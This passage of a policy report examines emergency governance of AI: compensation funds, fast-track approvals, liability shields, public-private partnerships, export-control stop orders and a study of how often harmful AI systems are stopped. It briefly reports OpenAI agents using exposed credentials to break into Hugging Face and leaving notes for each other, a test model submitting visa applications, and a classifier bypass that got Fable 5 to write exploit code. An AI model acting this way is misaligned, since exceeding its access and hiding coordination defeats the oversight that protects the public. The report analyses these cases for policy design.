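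Injured people can instead apply to a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. They must file within one year of receiving the product and show that it directly caused a serious injury or death. The fund pays death benefits, as well as medical bills and lost income that insurance and other programs haven't covered, but it doesn't compensate for pain. Courts can't review its decisions.

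The fund handled COVID-19 badly. According to GAO, it received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 in response to the pandemic. The table uses figures from *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), published by HRSA, the health agency that runs the fund.

| COVID-19 claims at June 1, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 6,745 |
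| Denied because the claimant didn't submit medical records | 2,944 |
| Denied because the claimant missed the deadline | 2,633 |
| Denied for lack of proof or of a covered injury | 1,457 |
| Denied because the fund didn't cover the product | 264 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid so far | 60 |

The fund had therefore paid fewer than one claim in 200. Many people fall ill after a vaccination for unrelated reasons, so this low rate doesn't show that the other claimants deserved money. But the fund made about three-quarters of its denials because of missing records or late filing, without deciding what had caused the injury. About 7% of the claims it judged on the medical evidence succeeded.

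Payments can also be tiny. One person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after the 2009 flu vaccine received $30.93, according to HRSA (2025).

### Accelerated product assessment in the European Union

The European Union can speed up product approval in an emergency without lowering the safety standard. Many products sold there need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the legal safety requirements, and an independent body must carry out the check for riskier products. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) and a companion directive allow shortcuts in this process once the Council has activated the internal market's emergency mode and the Commission has listed the goods covered.

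Testing bodies must then try to assess those goods first. A national authority can also allow a product onto its own market before the independent check if the maker shows that the product meets all the essential requirements. The Commission can extend this permission to the whole Union. The permission expires no later than the end of the emergency mode.

These shortcuts have been available only since May 2026. They cover protective equipment, machinery, radio equipment and other physical products, but not AI systems as such. Under a separate exception in the EU's AI Act, a national authority can allow a high-risk system into use while its assessment is still under way. The authority must have an exceptional reason, such as protecting lives or key infrastructure, and must conclude that the system meets the act's requirements. In urgent cases, police and civil protection agencies can start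 using a system first and apply for approval afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard its output.

The European approach is safer when the tests already exist and the delay comes from a queue at the testing bodies. It helps less with a new kind of AI agent, because people may not yet know how to show that it is safe.

### Emergency electricity orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order power plants to run when a sudden rise in demand or a shortage causes an emergency. The order can override pollution limits, but if it does, it expires within 90 days unless the secretary renews it.

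AI's electricity use is now part of the justification for emergency power orders. On May 17, 2026, during a heat wave, the grid operator PJM asked for authority over backup generators at data centers and other large sites in its region, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The energy secretary agreed the next day in *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), citing growing demand from AI data centers as well as the weather. PJM could use the generators only as a last resort before cutting off customers, and had to report any use within a day. The order exempted hospitals, emergency call centers and water plants, and expired after three days.

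Many backup generators burn diesel, and Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, reported that similar orders in January could expose nearby communities to dangerous emissions. Such orders could also interfere with the response to a cyberattack, because a data center that burned its fuel to help the grid would have less left if attackers then cut its power. Operators running AI models that defenders rely on should therefore ask for an exemption in advance.

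The department has used the same power to keep old coal plants open for much longer. According to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*, in May 2025 the department ordered the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan to stay open just before its planned retirement, which the regional grid operator had approved in 2022 after finding no reliability problem. The department kept renewing the order. PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026) reported that keeping the plant open had cost about $259 million by September 2026. Customers will pay even if a court overturns the orders, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026).

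The D.C. Circuit ruled against the department on September 11, calling the power "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop". The department replied that its orders had prevented blackouts, and that Campbell had supplied more than 650 megawatts every day during severe winter storms. That shows the plant was useful, but not that an emergency order was the only way to get the electricity. The department issued another 90-day order for Campbell in November (Department of Energy, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders*, 2026). The court has since rejected the department's bid to overturn the September decision (Howland, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, 2026).

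The data-center order fits the court's description much better because the grid operator asked for it, had already taken other steps, and needed it for three days.

### Emergency approval for three AI systems

No American law provides emergency approval for AI in general. The table shows who currently decides in three cases and what a temporary approval could require. The tests and time limits in the table are suggestions.

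| Case | Who approves now | Minimum test | What to log | End date | Route back to ordinary review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that predicts which hospital patients will get worse | The FDA, if it is a medical device | Compare its predictions with the hospital's past cases | Each prediction, the staff's response and the patient's outcome | 90 days | FDA review using the logged results |
| An agent that repairs government networks | A senior official at each agency | Attack it on a copy of the network | Every command, in a log the agent can't alter | 14 days | The agency's full security authorization |
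| A restricted cyber model for more defenders | The developer | Try to misuse it through a new user's account | Each session and each flaw found | 30 days | The developer's normal release review |

**The hospital tool** has a precedent. In 2020 the FDA gave emergency authorization to CLEWICU, software that predicts which intensive-care patients are likely to deteriorate, and it cleared a version through ordinary review the following year. Local testing matters because such tools can perform much worse in practice than their makers expect. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers found that a widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of the patients who developed it.

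This route would be unavailable in a cyberattack, since no disease agent would be involved. But a model that only searches hospital software for flaws generally isn't a medical device, so it wouldn't need the FDA's permission.

Before an AI agent can run on government networks, an agency official must formally accept the security risk by granting an "authority to operate", which often takes months. Officials can already grant this authority with conditions and an end date, so they may not need a new statute, but they do need an agent that has been tested beforehand.

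The tests should include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file that the agent will read. The agent should start with read-only access, and a person should approve each repair until the agent has a good record. Its passwords should expire when the approval does, because OpenAI's agents used exposed login credentials to break into Hugging Face.

The cyber model doesn't require a federal licence, and the June 2026 executive order doesn't authorize one. An emergency approval would therefore have no legal ban to lift. It could still help if it settled objections from the White House quickly or protected the developer from lawsuits.

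Ending the approval is easier for an AI model than for a drug, because a developer that hosts the model can cut off every user within minutes. But attackers who got in through a defender's account would still know about any flaws they had found.

### Whether protection from lawsuits speeds supply

The 1976 swine flu vaccination program is good evidence that liability protection can speed up an emergency response. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, which wouldn't supply it without protection. In August, Congress made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuits over vaccine injuries, and vaccinations began in October. About 45 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the program in December over cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The feared pandemic never came, so the program turned out to be unnecessary.

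Protecting companies from liability may not be enough if users have no protection. In 2003 the US government planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox, and had already shielded the companies and hospitals from lawsuits. Fewer than 40,000 workers volunteered. Many doubted that an attack was likely, but health workers' unions also objected that there was no plan to compensate injuries. Congress created a compensation fund that April, after most of the volunteers had come forward.

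Critics object that a company with immunity has less reason to be careful. Suppose a developer would earn $4 million from an emergency contract. Its model might have two faults, each with a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage, or an average of $5 million per fault. A $2 million test would catch one fault, but no test would catch the other.

| Legal rule | Expected result if it tests | Expected result if it skips the test | What the developer does |
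|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | Loses $3 million | Loses $6 million | Refuses the contract |
| Full immunity | Gains $2 million | Gains $4 million | Supplies the model untested |
| Immunity only if it tests | Gains $2 million | Loses $6 million | Tests the model and supplies it |

The example leaves out other reasons for care, such as regulation, a company's reputation and its hope of further contracts. The PREP Act's liability protection covered the vaccines from Emergent's Baltimore plant, but testing and FDA inspections still kept the contaminated batch from the public. AI developers face no equivalent inspections, so removing liability would take away a larger share of their reasons to be careful.

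### Making protection conditional

American law already has conditional protection of this kind. Since 2015, power companies have been immune from penalties for breaking environmental rules, but only as far as was necessary to comply with an emergency electricity order. The SAFETY Act of 2002 caps a company's liability for approved antiterrorism products at the amount of insurance the Department of Homeland Security requires it to carry. The company can lose this protection if it deliberately misled the department in its application.

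The SAFETY Act can cover cybersecurity products, which makes it the closest precedent for protecting AI defenders from liability. But its protection applies only after the secretary of homeland security determines that an act of terrorism has occurred. Reviewing an application takes about four months, so a developer would have to apply before the crisis, and the approval might not cover the newer AI model it had by then.

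A law for AI could protect a developer from liability if it passed the agreed tests, kept complete logs, reported failures within a day and supplied the model only to approved users. These conditions need to be easy to check. If a developer had to show it acted "reasonably", its lawyers couldn't tell it beforehand whether it was protected, and it might hold back the model as it would with no protection.

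The people harmed would still need compensation. Patients can't refuse an AI agent that is repairing their hospital's network, as they often can an unapproved drug. If that agent deletes records or shuts down a pharmacy system, the losses may include injuries, canceled operations and lost wages. The PREP Act's fund wouldn't cover many of these losses. An AI fund should accept such claims, use the developer's logs as evidence and give people more than a year to file. Charging developers a fee based on their models' past failures would also give them a reason to prevent faults that the required tests don't catch.

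## Public-private partnerships

A public-private partnership is a lasting arrangement in which government and firms share a project's funding, risk, information or control. It can give the government a say in how a company makes a product, whereas protection from lawsuits can only persuade the company to supply it. A partnership lies between an ordinary purchase and nationalization, in which the state takes over the whole business, as Britain did with its coal mines in 1947.

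| | Plain purchase | Partnership | Nationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The government pays for the finished product | Both sides pay for the work | The state pays for everything |
| Risk | The seller loses if the product fails | The contract divides the loss | The state bears the loss |
| Information | Officials see the product | Officials also see the work in progress | The state holds all the records |
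| Control | The seller runs the project | The firm runs it, but officials can steer or end it | The state runs it |

### Operation Warp Speed

The best-known emergency partnership is Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced on May 15, 2020. It aimed to deliver 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The health and defense departments ran it together. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, was its chief scientific adviser, and General Gustave Perna, an army logistics commander, ran its operations.

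Officials backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. If each vaccine had a one in four chance of working and their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 82%. If vaccines that shared a technology always succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 58%, or to 25% if all six used the same technology.

GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) reported that the first production contract with each company was for 100 million doses.

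| Company | Technology | First production contract | When the government paid | Progress by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | Authorized December 11 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Authorized December 18 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1 billion | At milestones | Authorized February 27 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Final-stage trial results |
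| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | At milestones | Final-stage results from Britain only |
| Sanofi | Protein | $1.8 billion | At milestones | Still in mid-stage trials |

The milestone payments let companies start large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Some companies also combined trial phases or ran animal studies alongside human trials. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that every company still did early safety work, testing its vaccine on a small number of people before starting a large trial.

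Many of the deals were "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules, so officials could negotiate different terms with each company. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and early manufacturing work. Its August contract set a price of $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if it won authorization by the end of January. Moderna met that deadline, so the first 100 million doses cost about $19.55 each including the April money, five cents more than Pfizer's price. Sharing the risk gave Moderna cash during trials and gave the government a view of the work, but it didn't make those doses cheaper.

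The government could also monitor manufacturing at every company except Pfizer, which had taken no development money. Officials at the plants could spot shortages early and respond. Companies were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within one week. The partnership listed the critical supplies that the six vaccines shared, expedited deliveries and put priority ratings on supply contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and officials asked the military to lend 16 people as quality-control staff at two sites.

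The first Americans outside the trials got their shots on December 14, 2020, seven months after the program began. Production was slower than planned at first. By the end of January, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had promised to deliver by the end of March. By March 27 the government had distributed 180.6 million doses, including some from Johnson & Johnson, and had committed at least $20 billion.

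### What went wrong, and why the program still worked

GAO's main criticism was of how the vaccine was distributed. In September 2020, it recommended that the health secretary set a time frame for a national distribution plan and explain how federal agencies would coordinate with those outside the federal government. In January 2021, it reported that the rollout hadn't met expectations. State officials often didn't know how many doses they would get, or when. Federal officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December, but health workers had recorded only about 2.8 million shots by then.

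An AI partnership could easily repeat this mistake by delivering software patches to hospitals that have nobody to install them.

It's also hard to say how much the partnership contributed. Pfizer shared the least with the government and was the first to win authorization. It had its own money and factories, so a guaranteed buyer was enough. Moderna probably needed much more help. The program spent heavily on vaccines that did little for Americans in the emergency. Novavax won authorization only in July 2022, and AstraZeneca and Sanofi never did. Nobody knew in advance which vaccines would work, so this spending isn't evidence of waste.

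The COVID-19 vaccine effort benefited from several conditions that may not exist in an AI emergency. Scientists had been working on the underlying technologies for years, partly with public money. The Pentagon's research agency, for example, had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013. Congress provided billions of dollars quickly, and companies could expect to sell a successful vaccine around the world. The FDA also had an established way to test vaccines, and companies couldn't sell one without its permission, so everyone knew what counted as success. No agency has a comparable test for an AI system that defends hospitals, so a government would have to agree on one with developers before it could pay them for reaching milestones.

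### Voluntary testing of AI models

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a testing office in the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined the arrangement, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026).

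These agreements mainly provide for sharing information. The company still decides when to release its model, though it may find an official request hard to refuse. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to the testing agreements. The timing probably mattered too, because officials had used an export-control order against two of Anthropic's models that same month, and OpenAI could see that they might issue an order if it refused.

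The executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to design a broader voluntary framework by August 1, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Under the framework, the government can review a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives other trusted partners early access. If, during an attack, a developer finished a model that was much better at finding flaws, defenders could wait a month while officials examined it. Thirty days is a maximum, so officials could finish in a day, but it would help to decide beforehand who can shorten the review.

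Test results could also trigger emergency funding. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes that developers give CAISI two or three weeks to test a model before general release. If the tests showed that the model would expose critical infrastructure to attack, CAISI would tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA could then use its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help states, local governments and companies look for weaknesses and protect their networks.

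The proposal has the advantage of needing no new legislation, but officials can open the fund before an attack only if a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think that the mass release of a powerful hacking model would probably qualify. That is debatable, because the release of a model that could help many unknown attackers isn't obviously a specific incident. Congress also gave the fund only $20 million a year for fiscal years 2022 through 2026, which is little to divide among thousands of hospitals and water utilities.

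### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing as its own program, chose the first members and set the security rules, so in some ways it is barely a public-private partnership. The company wanted defenders to use its model to fix flaws before attackers got a similar one. One of the flaws the model found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it.

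The government soon had some influence over who received Anthropic's models, although no public contract specified who had final authority or how quickly officials had to decide. Anthropic gave the government access to Claude Mythos Preview after negotiations with the White House, and officials then opposed adding more companies to the program. By June, defenders were receiving the successor model, Mythos 5, under a program that Perez describes as run with the government.

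In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro (2026) also propose that the federal government fund a one-time $500 million matching credit for using frontier models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems. They would extend the work to energy, water, transportation and healthcare, and have agencies and developers test models together against realistic attacks. If the government matched private spending dollar for dollar, the credit would support $1 billion of work. But a small water utility may be unable to pay its half, so a matching credit could favor organizations that already have good defenses.

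### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

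1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into systems it shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House published five in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The five do not include a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

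In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The document creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows that laws might eventually make sense. A broken promise could still have legal consequences. For example, if a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, as it has done with false promises about privacy. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies.

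That task force is planning a system that would be more useful in an emergency, through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders then warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification". But at their first official meeting, on October 15, they discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

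### What the AI partnerships require in an emergency

The published terms of these arrangements require very little of anyone once a crisis begins.

| Arrangement | What companies do in ordinary times | What they have publicly promised for an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Give officials early access to new models | Nothing about delaying a release or supplying a model to others |
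| June 2026 framework | Give officials up to 30 days with a model before other partners get it | Nothing binding, since companies choose whether to take part |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic gives vetted defenders access to a restricted model | Nothing about adding users or continuing the service |
| White House Accord | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | Nothing about pausing a model or lending computing |

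The government hasn't promised much either. It hasn't committed to paying for emergency access or to answering a developer's request within a fixed time.

The accord could still help in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. An internal team checking OpenAI's controls in May might have noticed that agents were leaving notes for each other in the package service. Finding the notes then would have been far better than any response in July. But if the team had missed them, the accord would not have required OpenAI to contact anyone when the monitoring tool raised its alert in June.

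### Speed, expertise and consent

Partnerships are useful mainly because the companies have most of the knowledge. Ball and Frazier point out that developers increasingly understand their models' capabilities weeks or months before the institutions that have to defend against them do. A reluctant company can obey an order without sharing what its engineers know. Companies are much more likely to explain which safeguards are weak, or to lend staff who can fix a fault, when they cooperate willingly.

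When a company consents, the government can also avoid the delay of a court case. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was still in litigation more than eight months after it began, whereas OpenAI delayed a major model without a court case. Ball and Frazier doubt that the president has clear legal power to compel testing before release, so a mandatory program might be challenged in court from the start.

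Companies have their own reasons to agree to federal testing. A developer that skipped it would face terrible publicity, and probably stricter laws, if criminals then used its model in a wave of cyberattacks. This incentive is strongest when the public can easily understand the danger, and much weaker when testing would delay a profitable model because of a risk that only specialists recognize.

### Capture

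Capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. Partnerships make it more likely, because officials depend on the companies' cooperation and often hire from them. Members of Congress complained about Moncef Slaoui's arrangement with Operation Warp Speed. He worked as a contractor, which exempted him from federal rules on conflicting investments. He sold his Moderna holdings but kept about $10 million of shares in GSK, which was Sanofi's partner in the program.

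There is little evidence that this affected which vaccines Americans received. The FDA judged the vaccines separately and never authorized Sanofi's. The White House Accord has a weaker safeguard, since each company hires the auditor that checks it. Companies also hire the accounting firms that audit their finances, but those firms follow common standards and a regulator inspects their work. AI auditors don't yet have common standards or a regulator.

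Industry may also have influenced the June executive order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. The companies got most of the reduction they wanted, but that doesn't prove regulatory capture, because a shorter period also gets the model to defenders sooner. It would be more worrying if officials had ignored CAISI testers who said they needed 90 days.

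### Large companies and secret rules

In September 2026, 28 organizations wrote to President Trump to object that his administration was keeping the new testing framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology headed the list of signatories, which included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They argued that limiting access to the largest developers could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and help the largest ones entrench their models.

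The letter gave no evidence that this had already happened, and the framework was only weeks old. But the mechanism is plausible, because a large developer that knows what officials will test can prepare during training, while a start-up without that knowledge may have to make changes just before release, when delays are most expensive. Early access to a model like Mythos can also help a large software company fix its products before smaller rivals can fix theirs.

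Public-private partnerships can help small companies compete with large ones. Operation Warp Speed gave Moderna and Novavax, neither of which had ever sold a vaccine, enough money to compete with Pfizer. Governments could help small AI developers in the same way by paying for testing and secure computing. The White House Accord, by contrast, asks companies to pay for auditors and several layers of oversight, which Google can afford far more easily than a start-up can.

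Some secrecy is reasonable. If the exact test questions were public, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry officials. The letter's signers accept that national security may justify withholding parts of the framework. Officials could keep the questions secret but publish who runs the tests, what they test for and who decides what happens next.

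Operation Warp Speed made several of its deals through Advanced Technology International, a private firm that manages a defense consortium. Watchdog groups complained that this kept the terms from the public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could still read the agreements, and it published a comparison of their terms in April 2021, less than a year after the program began. An AI partnership could give GAO the same access from the start.

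### Companies that can withdraw

Warp Speed's lawyers planned for the possibility that a company would pull out. Five of the six companies agreed that if they went bankrupt or made a business decision to stop producing or selling their vaccine, they would license the formula and know-how to another manufacturer, which could sell only to the government. Defense officials said they couldn't get Pfizer to agree because the government had played no part in developing its vaccine. This is a good argument for paying for some of the early work, because it gives officials something to bargain with.

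The clause had large gaps. It didn't apply if a company had quality problems, as happened in Baltimore, or sharply raised its prices, or if the government wanted a second manufacturer to increase supply. Defense officials also recognized that teaching another company to make the vaccine might take so long that buying a different vaccine would be better.

A government could protect itself by having working arrangements with several AI developers, much as officials backed six vaccines. Anthropic led in cybersecurity only briefly before OpenAI developed a model with similar abilities. With several developers available, one company's withdrawal would be only an inconvenience. Switching would still take preparation, because defenders would have to connect the second model to their systems and learn what it gets wrong.

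Governments can interrupt a partnership too. The export-control order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the defenders the government wanted to help. An agreement that named those defenders and recorded who was allowed to use the model might have let officials exempt them from the start.

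The terms of such an agreement could also draw on lessons from Operation Warp Speed. The government could pay two or three developers to build a service for hospitals, with most of the money due when the service passes a test designed by an outside body. It could place its own engineers in the companies during the work so that someone in government knows how the service runs. It should also spend some of the budget on technicians who can install the patches, since the vaccine program's worst delays began after manufacturers had delivered the doses.

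## Orders to restrict or stop an AI system

A stop order is a binding instruction to suspend or restrict an AI system or access to it. A law that provides for one has to settle what officials can stop, who may order it, what evidence they need, and how the service resumes. Stopping a model can mean closing one account, switching off one ability, withdrawing the model from the public, or shutting down the servers it runs on. In June 2026, an American export-control order led to the worldwide withdrawal of two of the most capable models, although officials had settled almost none of these points beforehand.

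### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model. Before the release, Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to bypass these safeguards.

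Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way past them. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's account, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

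At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to two of its models anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Because the requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

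Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that developers could hardly release any new model if such a bypass justified recalling one deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

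Sacks described a much more serious problem and said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's later tests support the company's view. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could repeat the tests.

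Access to the models returned in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to future models and quick warnings about serious bypasses. The public had gone without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks under an order that applied "until further notice" and set no conditions for lifting it.

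The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American hacker could use the bypass as easily as a foreign hacker, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5. The Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5, although bypassing Fable's safeguards gave them nothing they didn't already have. Officials may also have worried about Mythos reaching foreign adversaries, since Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's June 26 letter mentioned "diversion risks".

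### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog confirms that Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, was of this type. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

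Rozenshtein considers three things the department might claim to control:

- **The weights** fit export law best. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers it needed to fix the bypass.
- **Dangerous answers**, such as help with a cyberattack, could arguably count as controlled technology. To ban all foreign use on this ground, the department would have to argue that the model's filters weren't good enough.
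- **Any use of the model** is the most doubtful. Export rules haven't traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on American servers.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover remote access. The government could argue that the law already does, because a remote user gets most of a model's benefit without holding the weights, so controlling only the weights would achieve little. That argument is weak evidence of what the law now covers, though it is a good reason for Congress to change it.

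In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Representative Liccardo's office, some members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controlling emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one.

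Anthropic complied, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks, so the legal question remains open. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that cloud companies also face uncertainty, as many of them offer other developers' models to customers around the world.

### Executive Order 14409 and OpenAI's delay

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for the voluntary 30-day review of new models, ten days before the directive. Lutnick couldn't have relied on it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. That limit applies only to the section itself, so Commerce kept whatever export powers it already had. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers but, as Perez points out,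 doesn't specify who may halt a model that people are already using. Agencies had until August to design the voluntary review, so on June 12 officials and developers had no agreed procedure to follow.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 that month was much less disruptive. The government requested the delay before the general release, so the public didn't lose a service it already relied on, and the company released the model by July 9. However, officials don't have to give reasons or set an end date for a request, the company has no formal order to challenge in court, and a less cooperative developer can refuse.

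In August OpenAI restricted Astra, a model it was developing. Astra did so well in early tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out hacking ability at the company's "Critical" level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but it continued development. The company could act quickly because it had the test results and controlled the servers.

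### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how often anything stops an AI system that is causing harm. He drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, and set aside 80 incidents to develop his method. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified the other 1,400 under the same written rules. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure and judged the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

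Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. In the other 241, the system was most often stopped voluntarily by a company, as when Microsoft took its Tay chatbot offline in 2016.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the company or another private organization | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or other official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
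| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez found that legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. The pattern reversed for systems that act largely by themselves, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

The database behind the 80% figure leaves out many successes, because people seldom report a system that somebody stopped before it hurt anyone. The figure is therefore not the probability that a dangerous AI system will escape control. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez still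 counts the incident as not stopped.

The split between missing law and missing technology is less reliable. The two models initially agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases they had agreed on, he changed five. He also classified deepfakes that spread on platforms as a legal problem, but someone who doubts that platforms can reliably filter deepfakes would call many of these cases technical. The evidence is thinnest for software agents, which matter most in an AI emergency. They made up only six of the 30 largely autonomous systems that lacked a technical means of stopping, while 23 were vehicles or robots.

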